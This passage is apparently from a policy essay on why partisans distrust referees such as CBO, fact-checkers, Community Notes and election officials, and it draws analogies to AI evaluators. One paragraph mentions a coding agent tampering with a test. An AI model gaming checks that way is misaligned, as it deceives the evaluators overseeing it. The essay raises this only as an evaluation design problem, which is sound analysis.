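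These reviews don't test the more serious charge that CBO makes Democrats' laws look cheap and Republicans' tax cuts look expensive. Testing that requires comparing the estimates for individual laws with their actual costs. OpenTheBooks' *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a hostile report by a spending watchdog, acknowledges that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable and concentrates on a few big laws.

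Its main example is the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law, whose estimated cost rose from $788 billion in 2010 to $1.76 trillion in 2012. The first figure covers 2010 to 2019 and the second runs to 2022, so the second includes three more years with the law in full effect, as the report notes. It also compares CBO's 2014 projections with later spending. Insurance subsidies cost $694 billion against a forecast of nearly $1 trillion, and the expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, cost $873 billion against a forecast of $802 billion. Across the two combined, CBO had overestimated the cost of a Democratic law.

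The critics have a stronger case on the Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's 2022 climate and health law. CBO first expected it to reduce deficits by $238 billion, including revenue from stricter tax enforcement. In 2024 CBO added $428 billion to its projected deficits and, by O'Rourke's account, attributed $224 billion of that to the law's electric vehicle credits and lower fuel tax revenue. In May 2026, three Republican chairmen asked in the House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Smith, and Guthrie demand answers from CBO* (2026) why projected spending on Medicare's drug benefit had risen by $600 billion in a year, when CBO had expected the law's drug provisions to save $129 billion. The question is fair, although drug spending can rise for reasons unrelated to the law.

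CBO's reply on tax enforcement shows how hard it can be to check a forecast against results. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, pointed out that CBO had expected extra enforcement funding to raise $7.1 billion by 2024, but the tax authority had reported only $1.3 billion. CBO answered that the $1.3 billion came from a few specific programmes, and that slow hiring had already led it to lower its forecast. The true error is unknown because, according to CBO, the tax authority had never tracked the total.

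A few laws picked by critics or defenders can't show whether CBO's errors favor one party. That would require comparing the estimate for every major law of the past few decades with its actual cost, as far as possible, and sorting the errors by party. National Taxpayers Union's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* describes a bill that would make CBO collect the comparisons. Collecting them seems a good idea whatever the result.

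### The argument from staff donations

On June 3, 2025, Leavitt told reporters that no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000, while many had given to Democrats in every election. NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted* quotes her as concluding that the office had become "partisan and political". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group, had matched 84% of CBO's staff to voter registration records and found that 79% of those matched were Democrats and 12.5% were Republicans.

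About three in four registered voters in the city of Washington are Democrats, so an office that hired there without asking about politics could easily end up with a similarly Democratic staff. By law, CBO must hire without regard to party. For most posts, it also considers whether outsiders would see the candidate as free of political bias. It forbids staff to donate to members of Congress. Swagel served in George W. Bush's administration. None of this fully answers the critics' stronger argument that colleagues who share a political outlook may share blind spots and miss one another's mistakes. CBO also doesn't publish its employees' names, so critics have had to compile their own information about the staff.

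CBO has repeatedly given Republicans numbers to use against Democratic presidents in their biggest fights, which it would not often have done if its staff's politics had tilted the estimates left. In 1994 it found that Bill Clinton's health plan would raise deficits in its early years, when Clinton had promised to lower them. In 2009 its director, Douglas Elmendorf, told senators that the Democrats' health bills would not slow the growth of federal health spending, and Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, suggested that Elmendorf run for Congress. In 2021 CBO estimated that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and add $54 billion to deficits, and Bernie Sanders objected to both the figure and the reasoning. The findings are better evidence of CBO's impartiality than the complaints are, because partisans complain about fair judges too.

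### Needed in Congress, little known outside it

Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, told O'Rourke in May 2025 that CBO was "wrong more often than right". After the November hearing, he asked CBO in a written question to prioritize an estimate of a bill on Medicare drug payments. Arrington has also both criticized CBO and cited it. In April 2026, he cited "the non-partisan CBO" on a falling deficit in a statement among the House Budget Committee's *Press Releases* (2026). The letter about drug spending followed in May, with another call for independent scrutiny. In August, he quoted CBO again in the House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026), because revenue had beaten its forecast.

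Members behave like this partly because they have little choice. Budget rules limit how much a bill may add to deficits, and Congress usually uses CBO's figures to check whether bills comply. A sponsor without a CBO score can find it hard to get a vote. The dependence isn't complete, as the Senate's change of baseline showed. The White House budget office also generally uses its own estimates to enforce one of the main deficit laws. Members also know they will be in the minority one day. Joyce argues that the estimates that constrain a Republican president will constrain a Democratic one later. He worries that the budget committees no longer defend CBO against the White House.

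Voters are under no such pressure, and there is little evidence of what they think of CBO. Pew's regular surveys of how Americans rate federal agencies cover the postal service and the tax authority but not CBO, so there is no good measure of how much trust in it differs by party. When Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, explained the baseline at the November hearing, he joked that seven people were listening at home. Most people probably hear of CBO only when a politician praises or attacks it, and in 2025 Republican voters heard their own leaders attack it for months. We can learn a good deal from CBO's survival about how to keep legislators using a referee, but almost nothing about whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats would both believe one.

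### The office that Congress closed

Congress shut down the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), although its formal structure looked safer than CBO's. Congress had set it up in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Its reports usually laid out options without choosing between them. Some Republicans, led by Amo Houghton of New York, fought to keep it, but the new Republican majority ended its funding, about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

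Two months later the same majority was in a budget standoff with Clinton that shut down much of the government. Among other things, it demanded that Clinton balance the budget using CBO's numbers, and he agreed. OTA produced nothing Republicans could use in this way. Its reports could take two years and often arrived after the vote they might have informed, and neither chamber's rules required them. Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own budget, and they could close OTA without making any bill harder to pass.

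There were other reasons. Some conservatives still resented OTA's doubts about Reagan's missile defence plan, and some members thought that other congressional offices could do its work. Two cases are too few to show how much each reason mattered. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that a balanced board is enough, since OTA had one and CBO never has, though both depend equally on a yearly vote for their money. Swagel asked for $75.8 million for 2026 in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*. Most AI evaluators are so far in OTA's position, because members of Congress may find their reports useful but never have to wait for one before voting.

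### After the 2026 midterms

Only Congress chooses CBO's director, so a president can't nominate one. That arrangement looked more valuable in November 2026, when Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency. The GAO had repeatedly found that the administration was illegally withholding money, and its head can sue over it. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported Democrats' complaint that Republicans were rushing to fill the post, which has a 15-year term, before they lost control of Congress. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, promised a "bipartisan process" instead, according to *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026).

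Congress can choose the director, however, and will soon have to do so. Swagel's term ends on January 3, 2027, although the law lets a director stay until a successor arrives. When congressional leaders appointed Swagel in 2019 and again in 2023, each party controlled one chamber, so a Democrat and a Republican had to agree. If Democrats controlled both chambers, they could fill the post without Republican consent.

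## Why do Republicans and Democrats disagree about fact-checkers?

In early 2019, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*, compare this with views of news organisations, which 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats thought one-sided. Both parties trusted fact-checkers more than the press, but the partisan gap was wider for fact-checkers (41 percentage points) than for the press (32), because the share who saw bias fell by 28 points among Democrats and only 19 among Republicans.

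Newer polls ask different questions. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports that 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for social media companies to have independent fact-checkers verify health posts. The gap is only 18 points, but that doesn't show that Republicans now view fact-checkers more favorably, because people can accept fact-checkers and still think they lean left. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 39% of Americans said they were very likely to consider information factual if it came from a non-partisan source, and only 17% if the media had verified it. Fact-checkers are usually journalists who call themselves non-partisan, so trust in them may depend a good deal on which description comes to mind.

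### What a certificate covers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists, certifies fact-checkers around the world. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists the five commitments that signatories make: to be non-partisan and fair, and to be open about their sources, funding, methods and corrections. The network breaks these down into 31 criteria. For example, signatories can't endorse candidates or campaign for policies, and independent signatories must name every funder that supplies 5% or more of their revenue. Readers should be able to repeat a fact-check using the evidence it cites. No government, party or politician may control a signatory's editorial work.

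An applicant to the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles pays $200 towards the cost of an outside assessor, who knows the region's journalism and compares the applicant's work with the criteria. The assessor can ask for changes before recommending approval or rejection. According to the network's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles*, at least six members of its advisory board must then vote in favour, and a rejected applicant can appeal or try again with a different assessor. Most signatories renew every year. The network reviewed 226 applications in a year and certified 116, according to the Poynter article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

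A sceptic could still find weak points. Most of the voting board members run or work for fact-checking organisations, so they are judging their peers, although they don't vote on their own employers. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known American signatories. The International Fact-Checking Network lists among its past funders Meta, Google, the US State Department and the Open Society Foundations, which was founded by George Soros, whom many conservatives regard as an opponent. The criteria also restrict what staff may say in public about politics but don't require an organisation to hire people who disagree with one another, so conservatives' argument about CBO, that colleagues with similar politics may share blind spots, applies here too.

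### How Meta used the verdicts

Facebook, now part of Meta, began paying certified fact-checkers in December 2016. Its software flagged possibly false posts based on signals such as users' comments and how fast a post was spreading. Fact-checkers chose which of these claims to investigate, then published an article and a rating. In the first week of January 2025, for instance, PolitiFact gave a rating of false to a post on Threads, another Meta platform, claiming that 22 states would refuse to certify the presidential election.

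After a rating like that, Meta showed the post to fewer people, attached a warning that linked to the article and notified users who had shared it. Its software looked for similar posts and labelled those too. The person who wrote the post could correct it or appeal the rating. Fact-checkers could not delete anything, and Meta exempted politicians' posts from the process.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's third-party fact-checking programme in the United States on January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Sanders and Catalanello (2025) covered the decision in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, writing for PolitiFact, which was losing a contract. They reported that Trump had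 threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison and, when asked whether the change was a response to his threats, answered, "Probably, yeah." They also reported that Meta had previously advertised a survey in which 63% of people who had seen the fact-check warnings thought Meta applied them fairly.

Fact-checkers replied two days later in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They called his charge of bias false, pointed out that Meta had required all of them to hold the network's certificate, and said that Meta's staff had always decided what happened to a post after a rating. The letter is persuasive about Meta's control over posts. On bias, it mostly describes the certification process, which wouldn't convince anyone who doubts that process. Zuckerberg could have had political reasons for making the charge, but that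 wouldn't make it false.

### Do the verdicts lean left?

Conservative critics have counted PolitiFact's ratings for years. NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* found that, in late 2025, PolitiFact rated 52 of 62 statements by Trump and other Republicans "Mostly False" or worse, and that Democrats did much better. Academic researchers have also found that American fact-checkers examine Republican politicians more often and rate their statements false more often, according to two analyses cited in *How Politics Shape Views Toward Fact-Checking*, by Lyons, Merola and colleagues.

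Counts of "false" ratings can't show which party lies more, or whether fact-checkers are biased, because fact-checkers don't pick statements at random. Suppose politicians in each party make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 100 are false. A fact-checker examines 60 of the Republican statements, including 50 false ones, and 20 of the Democratic statements, including 10 false ones. Even if every verdict is correct, 83% of the Republican ratings are "false", compared with 50% of the Democratic ones, although the parties are equally honest. Equal percentages wouldn't prove fairness either, since a fact-checker could produce them by searching harder for mistakes in the more honest party.

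Lyons and colleagues mention three possible reasons for the imbalance: Republicans may say more false things, they may say more sensational things, or fact-checkers may choose claims unfairly. Holding office probably matters too, because the IFCN tells signatories to choose claims by their reach and importance, and in late 2025 the president was a Republican. A better test would draw statements at random from both parties' speeches and have people check them, as far as possible, without knowing who said them.

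There is more evidence about fact-checkers' verdicts. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies finding that fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually agree. This makes it unlikely that a single organisation is inventing falsehoods. Agreement is weaker evidence against a bias that most fact-checkers share, and it can't be measured for claims that only one of them chose to check.

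The best evidence of a real difference between the parties in sharing misinformation comes from Community Notes, corrections that users of X (formerly Twitter) write, rather than professional fact-checkers. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They found that notes rated helpful in this way flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and they report that the result isn't simply due to X having more Republican users. Users still choose which posts to write notes about and often cite professional fact-checks, so this isn't a fully independent check. But the finding makes it hard to attribute the whole imbalance to liberal journalists.

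If the difference is real, a fair fact-checker has to rule against Republicans more often. As in the example of the Blue and Red readers, reasonable people who began with a better opinion of Republicans could lose trust in the fact-checker for that reason alone.

### Distrust among people who have hardly read them

That explanation only works if people follow fact-checkers' verdicts, and many don't. Lyons and colleagues surveyed 6,067 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden in February 2019. Few knew much about fact-checking. Most liked the idea and wanted more of it, but were much less sure that fact-checkers were unbiased or accurate.

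Conservatives viewed fact-checkers less favourably in Sweden, Germany and Spain, but not clearly so in the other three countries. In Germany, the far left and the far right differed by about 0.19 on a favourability scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for age, education, political knowledge and other attitudes. Discontent with the political system was a more consistent predictor. People who were dissatisfied with democracy had less favourable views in every country except Poland, as did people who disliked the European Union in every country except France. The American pattern may therefore combine conservatism and distrust of elites, which are partly separate in Europe.

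These relationships were about as strong among people who barely knew what fact-checking was as among those who knew it well. If bad experiences with slanted verdicts were the main cause, the relationships should have been stronger among people who had seen more verdicts. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people instead judge fact-checkers by their general opinion of the media. Their survey can't establish causes, though, and all their measures together explained only 7% to 16% of the variation in favourability within each country.

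Party leaders probably helped to spread the distrust in America. Lyons and colleagues quote Mitt Romney's pollster saying in 2012 that the campaign would not be "dictated by fact-checkers". They also cite data from the 2014 elections showing that Republicans already viewed fact-checkers less favourably than Democrats did, especially if they knew a lot about politics. Those Republicans hear more of their leaders' attacks but also see more fact-checks, so the data don't show which mattered more. Gottfried told Poynter (2019) that the big partisan split opened in 2017, Trump's first year in office, though that date probably applies to opinions of the news media, which Pew had been measuring for decades.

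### Money and the power to punish

Republicans already distrusted fact-checkers in 2014, before Meta paid any of them or limited any posts on their advice. Meta's payments and penalties therefore cannot have started the disagreement, though both could have made it worse.

Even in 2025, after Meta's fact-checking programme had ended in America, 38% of the participating organisations that answered a survey got more than half of their revenue from Meta, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026). A fact-checker in that position might hesitate to annoy Meta. But that gives everybody a reason to be suspicious, so it does little to explain why Republicans were more suspicious than Democrats.

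Dependence on Meta more obviously weakened fact-checkers' ability to survive a political attack, because one executive could cancel so many contracts at once. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 61 American fact-checking projects at the end of 2025, down from 65 a year earlier. The Dispatch, a conservative site that had promised to carry on without Meta, has published almost nothing in its fact-check section since October 2025, although its editor says it has checked facts in other articles and hopes to restart. Few right-leaning outlets did this work, so the field badly needed it.

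The penalties gave people a personal reason to resent fact-checkers. A user whose post reached fewer people would see a fact-checker's name on the warning, but not the names of the Meta employees who had set the penalty. According to the open letter, people often blamed and harassed fact-checkers for Meta's decisions, and Meta ignored suggestions for less intrusive labels. But in the Boston University poll, 61% of Republicans thought it acceptable for platforms to remove inaccurate posts about public health, slightly more than accepted having fact-checkers verify posts on the subject. Many people seem comfortable with punishing falsehoods in principle but less comfortable with any particular person or group deciding what is false.

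NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran into similar trouble. One of its two founders, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages are conservative. The company publishes its nine criteria and how many points each is worth, so a site can see where it lost marks. But applying the criteria still takes judgement, and a low score can cost a site money because advertisers use the scores to decide which sites to avoid. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a Republican whom Trump chose days later to lead the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a censorship cartel.

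An AI evaluator would face the same problem if a bad result automatically delayed a model's release. The company and its political allies could blame the evaluator for a penalty that legislators had written.

### Believing a fact-checker one distrusts

Fact-checks can still work on people who distrust fact-checkers. Sanders and Catalanello cite a 2024 study in which warning labels reduced these people's belief in false news by nearly 13% and their sharing of it by nearly 17%.

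Lee and colleagues went further and told people that the fact-checker was biased. In April 2024 they showed 110 liberal and 106 conservative Americans the same 12 political headlines, six true and six false. One group saw no warnings. The others saw the false headlines with warnings from either a "Blue Fact-Checker", described as liberal and inclined to call conservative politicians liars, or a "Red Fact-Checker", described as conservative and inclined to call liberal politicians liars. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 7.

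| False headlines, average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning from Blue | Warning from Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals rating pro-liberal headlines | 3.77 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Conservatives rating pro-conservative headlines | 4.71 | 3.19 | 2.87 |
| Liberals rating pro-conservative headlines | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| Conservatives rating pro-liberal headlines | 2.45 | 1.73 | about 2.0 |

The bottom-right figure is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row and conservatives' average of 2.06 for those headlines across all three groups.

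Warnings worked best on false headlines that favored the reader's own side, regardless of which fact-checker issued them. Conservatives also rated pro-liberal falsehoods significantly lower when the liberal fact-checker rejected them, which is consistent with the theory that rulings are more persuasive when they go against the fact-checker's presumed allies. Liberals showed no corresponding effect.

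The experiment, however, tested its fact-checkers under favourable conditions. Both flagged the same headlines, all of them false, so each behaved fairly despite how it was described. Participants had also never heard a politician attack either one. The results suggest that people can accept individual findings from a body they think is biased, but not that they would come to trust it.

### Requiring agreement between opponents

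Community Notes deals with distrust by taking the decision away from professionals. Meta adopted the idea in the United States in April 2025, using the same open-source algorithm as X, according to de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or unhelpful (0). The software then looks for the numbers that best fit this equation:

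rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who like most notes. The two viewpoint numbers capture support that comes from one side only. The software infers viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without being told who is a Republican. The note term is the helpfulness that remains, and X's published rules have required it to reach about 0.40 before a note appears.

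Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater terms are all zero, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | No |

The equation for note A gives 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a rater on the left and 0 for a rater on the right. If 95 of its 100 raters were on the left, note A would have an average rating of 0.95, the same as note B would get from an even split. But its note term would still be zero, so recruiting more left-wing raters wouldn't help it. The real software shrinks its estimates towards zero, which makes the standard a little harder to meet.

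The equation does not include accuracy. If Note C were a correct note about a Republican senator and half the raters on the right refused to accept it, it would stay hidden. The open letter complained that many notes never appear for this reason. When a Washington Post columnist submitted 65 notes to Meta's version, Meta published three. *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, objected that the columnist had not measured whether misinformation rose or fell. That is a fair criticism of the headline, which called the system a failure, but three out of 65 is still poor coverage.

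Community Notes is also slow, since raters need time to arrive and agree. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant reduction in engagement with misinformation in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* They suggested that notes appeared too late to affect the hours when a post spreads fastest.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In the Boston University poll, 63% of Americans accepted independent fact-checkers for checking health posts, while 48% accepted community notes. But in an experiment with 1,450 Republicans in September 2025, Hegemann found that labels from Community Notes or an AI system reduced engagement with misleading political posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers did. In *Community notes increase trust in social media fact-checking*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that Americans on both sides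 trusted notes more than plain warning flags. They attributed this mainly to the explanation in the note, and much less to its being written by ordinary users. Professional fact-checkers could also put their reasons in the label.

### Juries with members from both parties

A politically balanced jury also gives both sides a say, but it can reach a verdict even when they disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 news stories from their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same stories. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals' ratings matched one another. This was not a very demanding standard, because the professionals agreed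 only moderately. The jurors also had little reason to skew their ratings to help their party.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to judge the legitimacy of hypothetical panels that would decide whether online posts were misleading. Respondents generally considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of ordinary users. Republicans rated the experts lower than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay jury. Respondents considered juries more legitimate if they were larger, politically balanced, knowledgeable about the news and able to discuss the case, and rated the best-designed ones about as highly as experts.

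Mixed panels may suit some AI evaluations, such as rating a chatbot's answers for political slant. They would struggle to tell whether a coding agent had tampered with a test, because detecting that takes technical skill. In such cases, a panel might do better to choose what to test and what counts as failure, and let specialists run the test and publish enough for specialists from the other side to check it.

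## What raises or lowers trust in the people who run elections?

In September 2024, 84% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans told Gallup they were confident that the votes in that year's presidential election would be counted accurately (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*). This gap of 56 percentage points was wider than the one Pew had found for fact-checkers. After Donald Trump won in November, University of California, San Diego surveys reported by Declare News found that 82% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought officials had counted the votes correctly. The two pollsters asked different questions, but wording can hardly explain a change that large. Most of the officials and machines were the same ones Republicans had distrusted in September.

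Election officials have worked with researchers to test ways to repair this distrust, often in randomized experiments. The evidence on what works is therefore better than for CBO or fact-checkers.

### Trust follows the winner

The party with more confidence in elections has changed before. In April 2020, with Trump in office, 75% of Republicans expected that year's elections to be fair and accurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Confidence in the fairness and accuracy of elections is lower*. By August 2022, after Trump had lost, only 46% expected the same of that year's midterms. Among Democrats, the share rose from 46% to 81% over the same period.

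After Trump's victory in 2024, Democrats became more doubtful again. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that the share of Democrats who trusted their state or local government to run fair elections had fallen from 88% to 72% in 17 months, while the Republican share had risen only from 67% to 70%. In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found no partisan gap in confidence about the coming midterms. The gap had closed mainly because Democrats had lost confidence, and overall confidence had dropped from 61% to 55% in two years.

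Democrats then won control of Congress in November. In *Survey*, the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the vote, so a change in who took the survey can't explain the shifts it found. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

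In a Pew survey of 10,247 adults that month, 81% of people who had voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, even though their party lost, as Van Green (2026) reported in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) reports that 94% of voters said the election had gone well in their own community, compared with 83% who said so of the whole country. The parties still disagreed sharply about whether officials had counted mail ballots properly.

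*Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, a research review by Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, offers two main explanations for the effect of winning on trust. One is emotional, since winning feels better than losing. The other is that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so a defeat surprises them and they look for a reason. In 2020 nearly 37% of Republicans expected Trump to win by "quite a bit", although he was well behind in the polls. Someone that sure of winning will find fraud a more plausible explanation for losing, much as the Red reader became suspicious of a judge who kept ruling for Blue.

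Losing an election is enough to reduce trust even if no politician alleges fraud, but politicians seem to affect how long the distrust lasts. Democrats were more suspicious than Republicans before the 2018 midterms, but the difference disappeared after Democrats won back the House. Many Republicans still distrusted the national count after their party won back the House in 2022. By then Trump had been telling them for two years that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election.

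After an election, the winners' answers to a poll are weak evidence of whether they trust the officials. The losers' answers are a better test of whether both sides find the officials credible.

### Thirty seconds with an election official

After 2020, many election officials began making short videos about how they protect the vote. In *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested ten videos on 8,338 people in the weeks after the 2022 midterms. They surveyed a national sample and separate samples from Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County. People in the four local samples watched either one of two videos about elections where they lived or a car advertisement. Before and after watching, they rated their trust in their own state's elections from 1 ("distrust a lot") to 4 ("trust a lot").

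A single video of about 30 seconds raised trust by 0.12 points on average, ranging from 0.07 in Los Angeles to 0.21 in Texas, where one of the videos was a Fox News interview with the state's top election official. The average gain was about a fifth as large as the initial gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the gap itself stayed about the same because trust rose on both sides. Gaudette and colleagues found no consistent difference in how the parties responded. The gain is still useful, and many people had expected Republicans to reject the videos altogether.

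The gains hardly spread to other places. Videos about a viewer's own state raised trust in other states' elections by only 0.04 points. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments*, found the same pattern when they showed a national sample a video of Stephen Richer, then the head of elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, explaining its safeguards. Viewers trusted Maricopa's count about 0.27 points more than people who saw a car advertisement did, but their trust in their own states' elections barely changed. The results were the same whether Richer spoke in a television interview or read almost the same words in a studio advertisement.

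Their other experiments suggest what makes a message work. A federal agency had produced a video about election safeguards that states could adapt with their own name and map. Viewers of the Idaho, California or Iowa version trusted that state's elections 0.16 points more than viewers of the federal version did. They may have preferred a state messenger, or found a video about Idaho more relevant to a question about Idaho. In Contra Costa County, California, a video about checking each ballot four times raised trust by 0.17 points, while one that quickly listed 48 safeguards raised it by 0.08. Three posters had no detectable effect.

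### When both parties vouch for the count

To reassure voters on both sides, Colorado made a video in which its Democratic secretary of state and a Republican predecessor agreed that the state's elections were secure. In an early report on their experiments, *Evaluating Practitioner Interventions to Increase Trust in Elections*, Gaudette and colleagues wrote that this video had no significant effect, and that it was the only one made by election officials whose estimated effects on trust were negative. In the main text of the final paper, they give no separate result for it. They combine it with Colorado's other video, as they had preregistered, and report a positive average effect for the two.

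The early result is weak evidence that the video backfired, since at most about 500 people saw it and the negative estimates could easily be chance. But it suggests that a Democrat and a Republican appearing together are less persuasive than one might hope. Gaudette and colleagues' explanation was that voters want to know why elections are secure, not just hear that they are.

Cao and Athey, in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, had more success with a message about how bipartisan oversight works. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterms, they recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email for a survey. Half answered a quiz question about who makes decisions in elections, with the chance of a $20 gift card for a correct answer, and then read that neither party could change the result alone. The other half read general information about the midterms. The message raised the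 share who fully trusted election results by about 5 percentage points, with similar effects in both parties.

About 12% of the people assigned to the message quit the survey, compared with less than 1% of the others. If the most suspicious people quit, those who stayed would look more trusting even if the message had no effect. Cao and Athey recalculated the effect under extreme assumptions about who had quit, and the effect remained.

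Official records then showed that the message had reduced turnout by 1.4 points. The drop was almost entirely among Republicans, especially those who didn't see Democrats as much of a threat. Turnout in that group was 59.5% with the message and 66.1% without it. Cao and Athey suggest that these voters felt less hostile to Democrats, or more certain that their own party would win, and so saw less need to vote.

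The Colorado video and Cao and Athey's message differ in several ways, including length, format and sample size, so comparing them can't prove that content was decisive. Still, knowing that neither party can alter a result alone gives a suspicious person a reason to trust the count even if every official is a partisan, whereas an endorsement from two politicians relies on that person trusting them.

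Election observers let each party check the count without relying on the other's word, but Americans say non-partisan observers would reassure them more. In a 2022 survey that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cite, 61% said non-partisan poll watchers would make them more confident in the results, while 43% said so of partisan ones. People aren't always good at predicting what would reassure them, but in a 2016 experiment that their review also describes, Americans who read about capable and unbiased international monitors did become more confident in the presidential election.

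### Endorsement by the distrustful side's own politicians

A Republican politician's statement that a Democrat won fairly should carry extra weight with other Republicans because it is surprising. In *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (2023), Clayton and Willer found that Republicans trusted elections more after seeing Republican politicians affirm the 2020 result. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, who include Clayton, list messages like these among the most promising approaches to raising trust.

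But Gaudette and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wuttke, Sichart and Foos in which messages from Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger had no effect. Both men are well-known Republicans who had publicly condemned Trump's conduct after the 2020 election. The messages may have failed because many Republican voters no longer saw the two men as being on their side. If so, this kind of endorsement is hard to keep using, since a politician who defends the count often enough may start to look like an opponent. We can't infer much from either result about what would happen if Trump himself endorsed an election he had lost.

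### Explaining a delay before it happens

Arizona held its election for governor on November 8, 2022, and news organisations didn't name a winner until November 14. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024), in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, used this delay to study whether slow counting damages trust even when nobody alleges fraud. They recruited nearly 10,000 Americans, most from outside Arizona. Half first watched a 40-second video in which the state's election office explained why accurate counting takes time. Everyone then read that the Democrat had won, and half also read that the result had taken six days.

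| Share who trusted Arizona's elections "some" or "a lot" | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video first | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Learning about the delay reduced trust by 6.5 points among people who hadn't seen the video. Among those who had seen it, trust was 2.6 points lower than in the group that got neither the video nor the news of the delay. By Lockhart and colleagues' figures, the video made up for about 4 of the 6.5 points, although they write in their abstract that it more than made up for the damage.

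Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats to both the delay and the video. The delay lowered trust by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats, and the video raised Republicans' trust by 7.5 points. Unlike the videos that affected both parties equally, this one probably narrowed the gap between them. It addressed something that one party found especially suspicious before viewers had drawn their own conclusions.

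Refuting individual claims of fraud has mostly failed to raise confidence in elections. Stagnaro and colleagues describe an experiment about Arizona's 2022 election in which corrections persuaded people that specific claims were false but didn't change their general view of election fraud.

### How long the gains last

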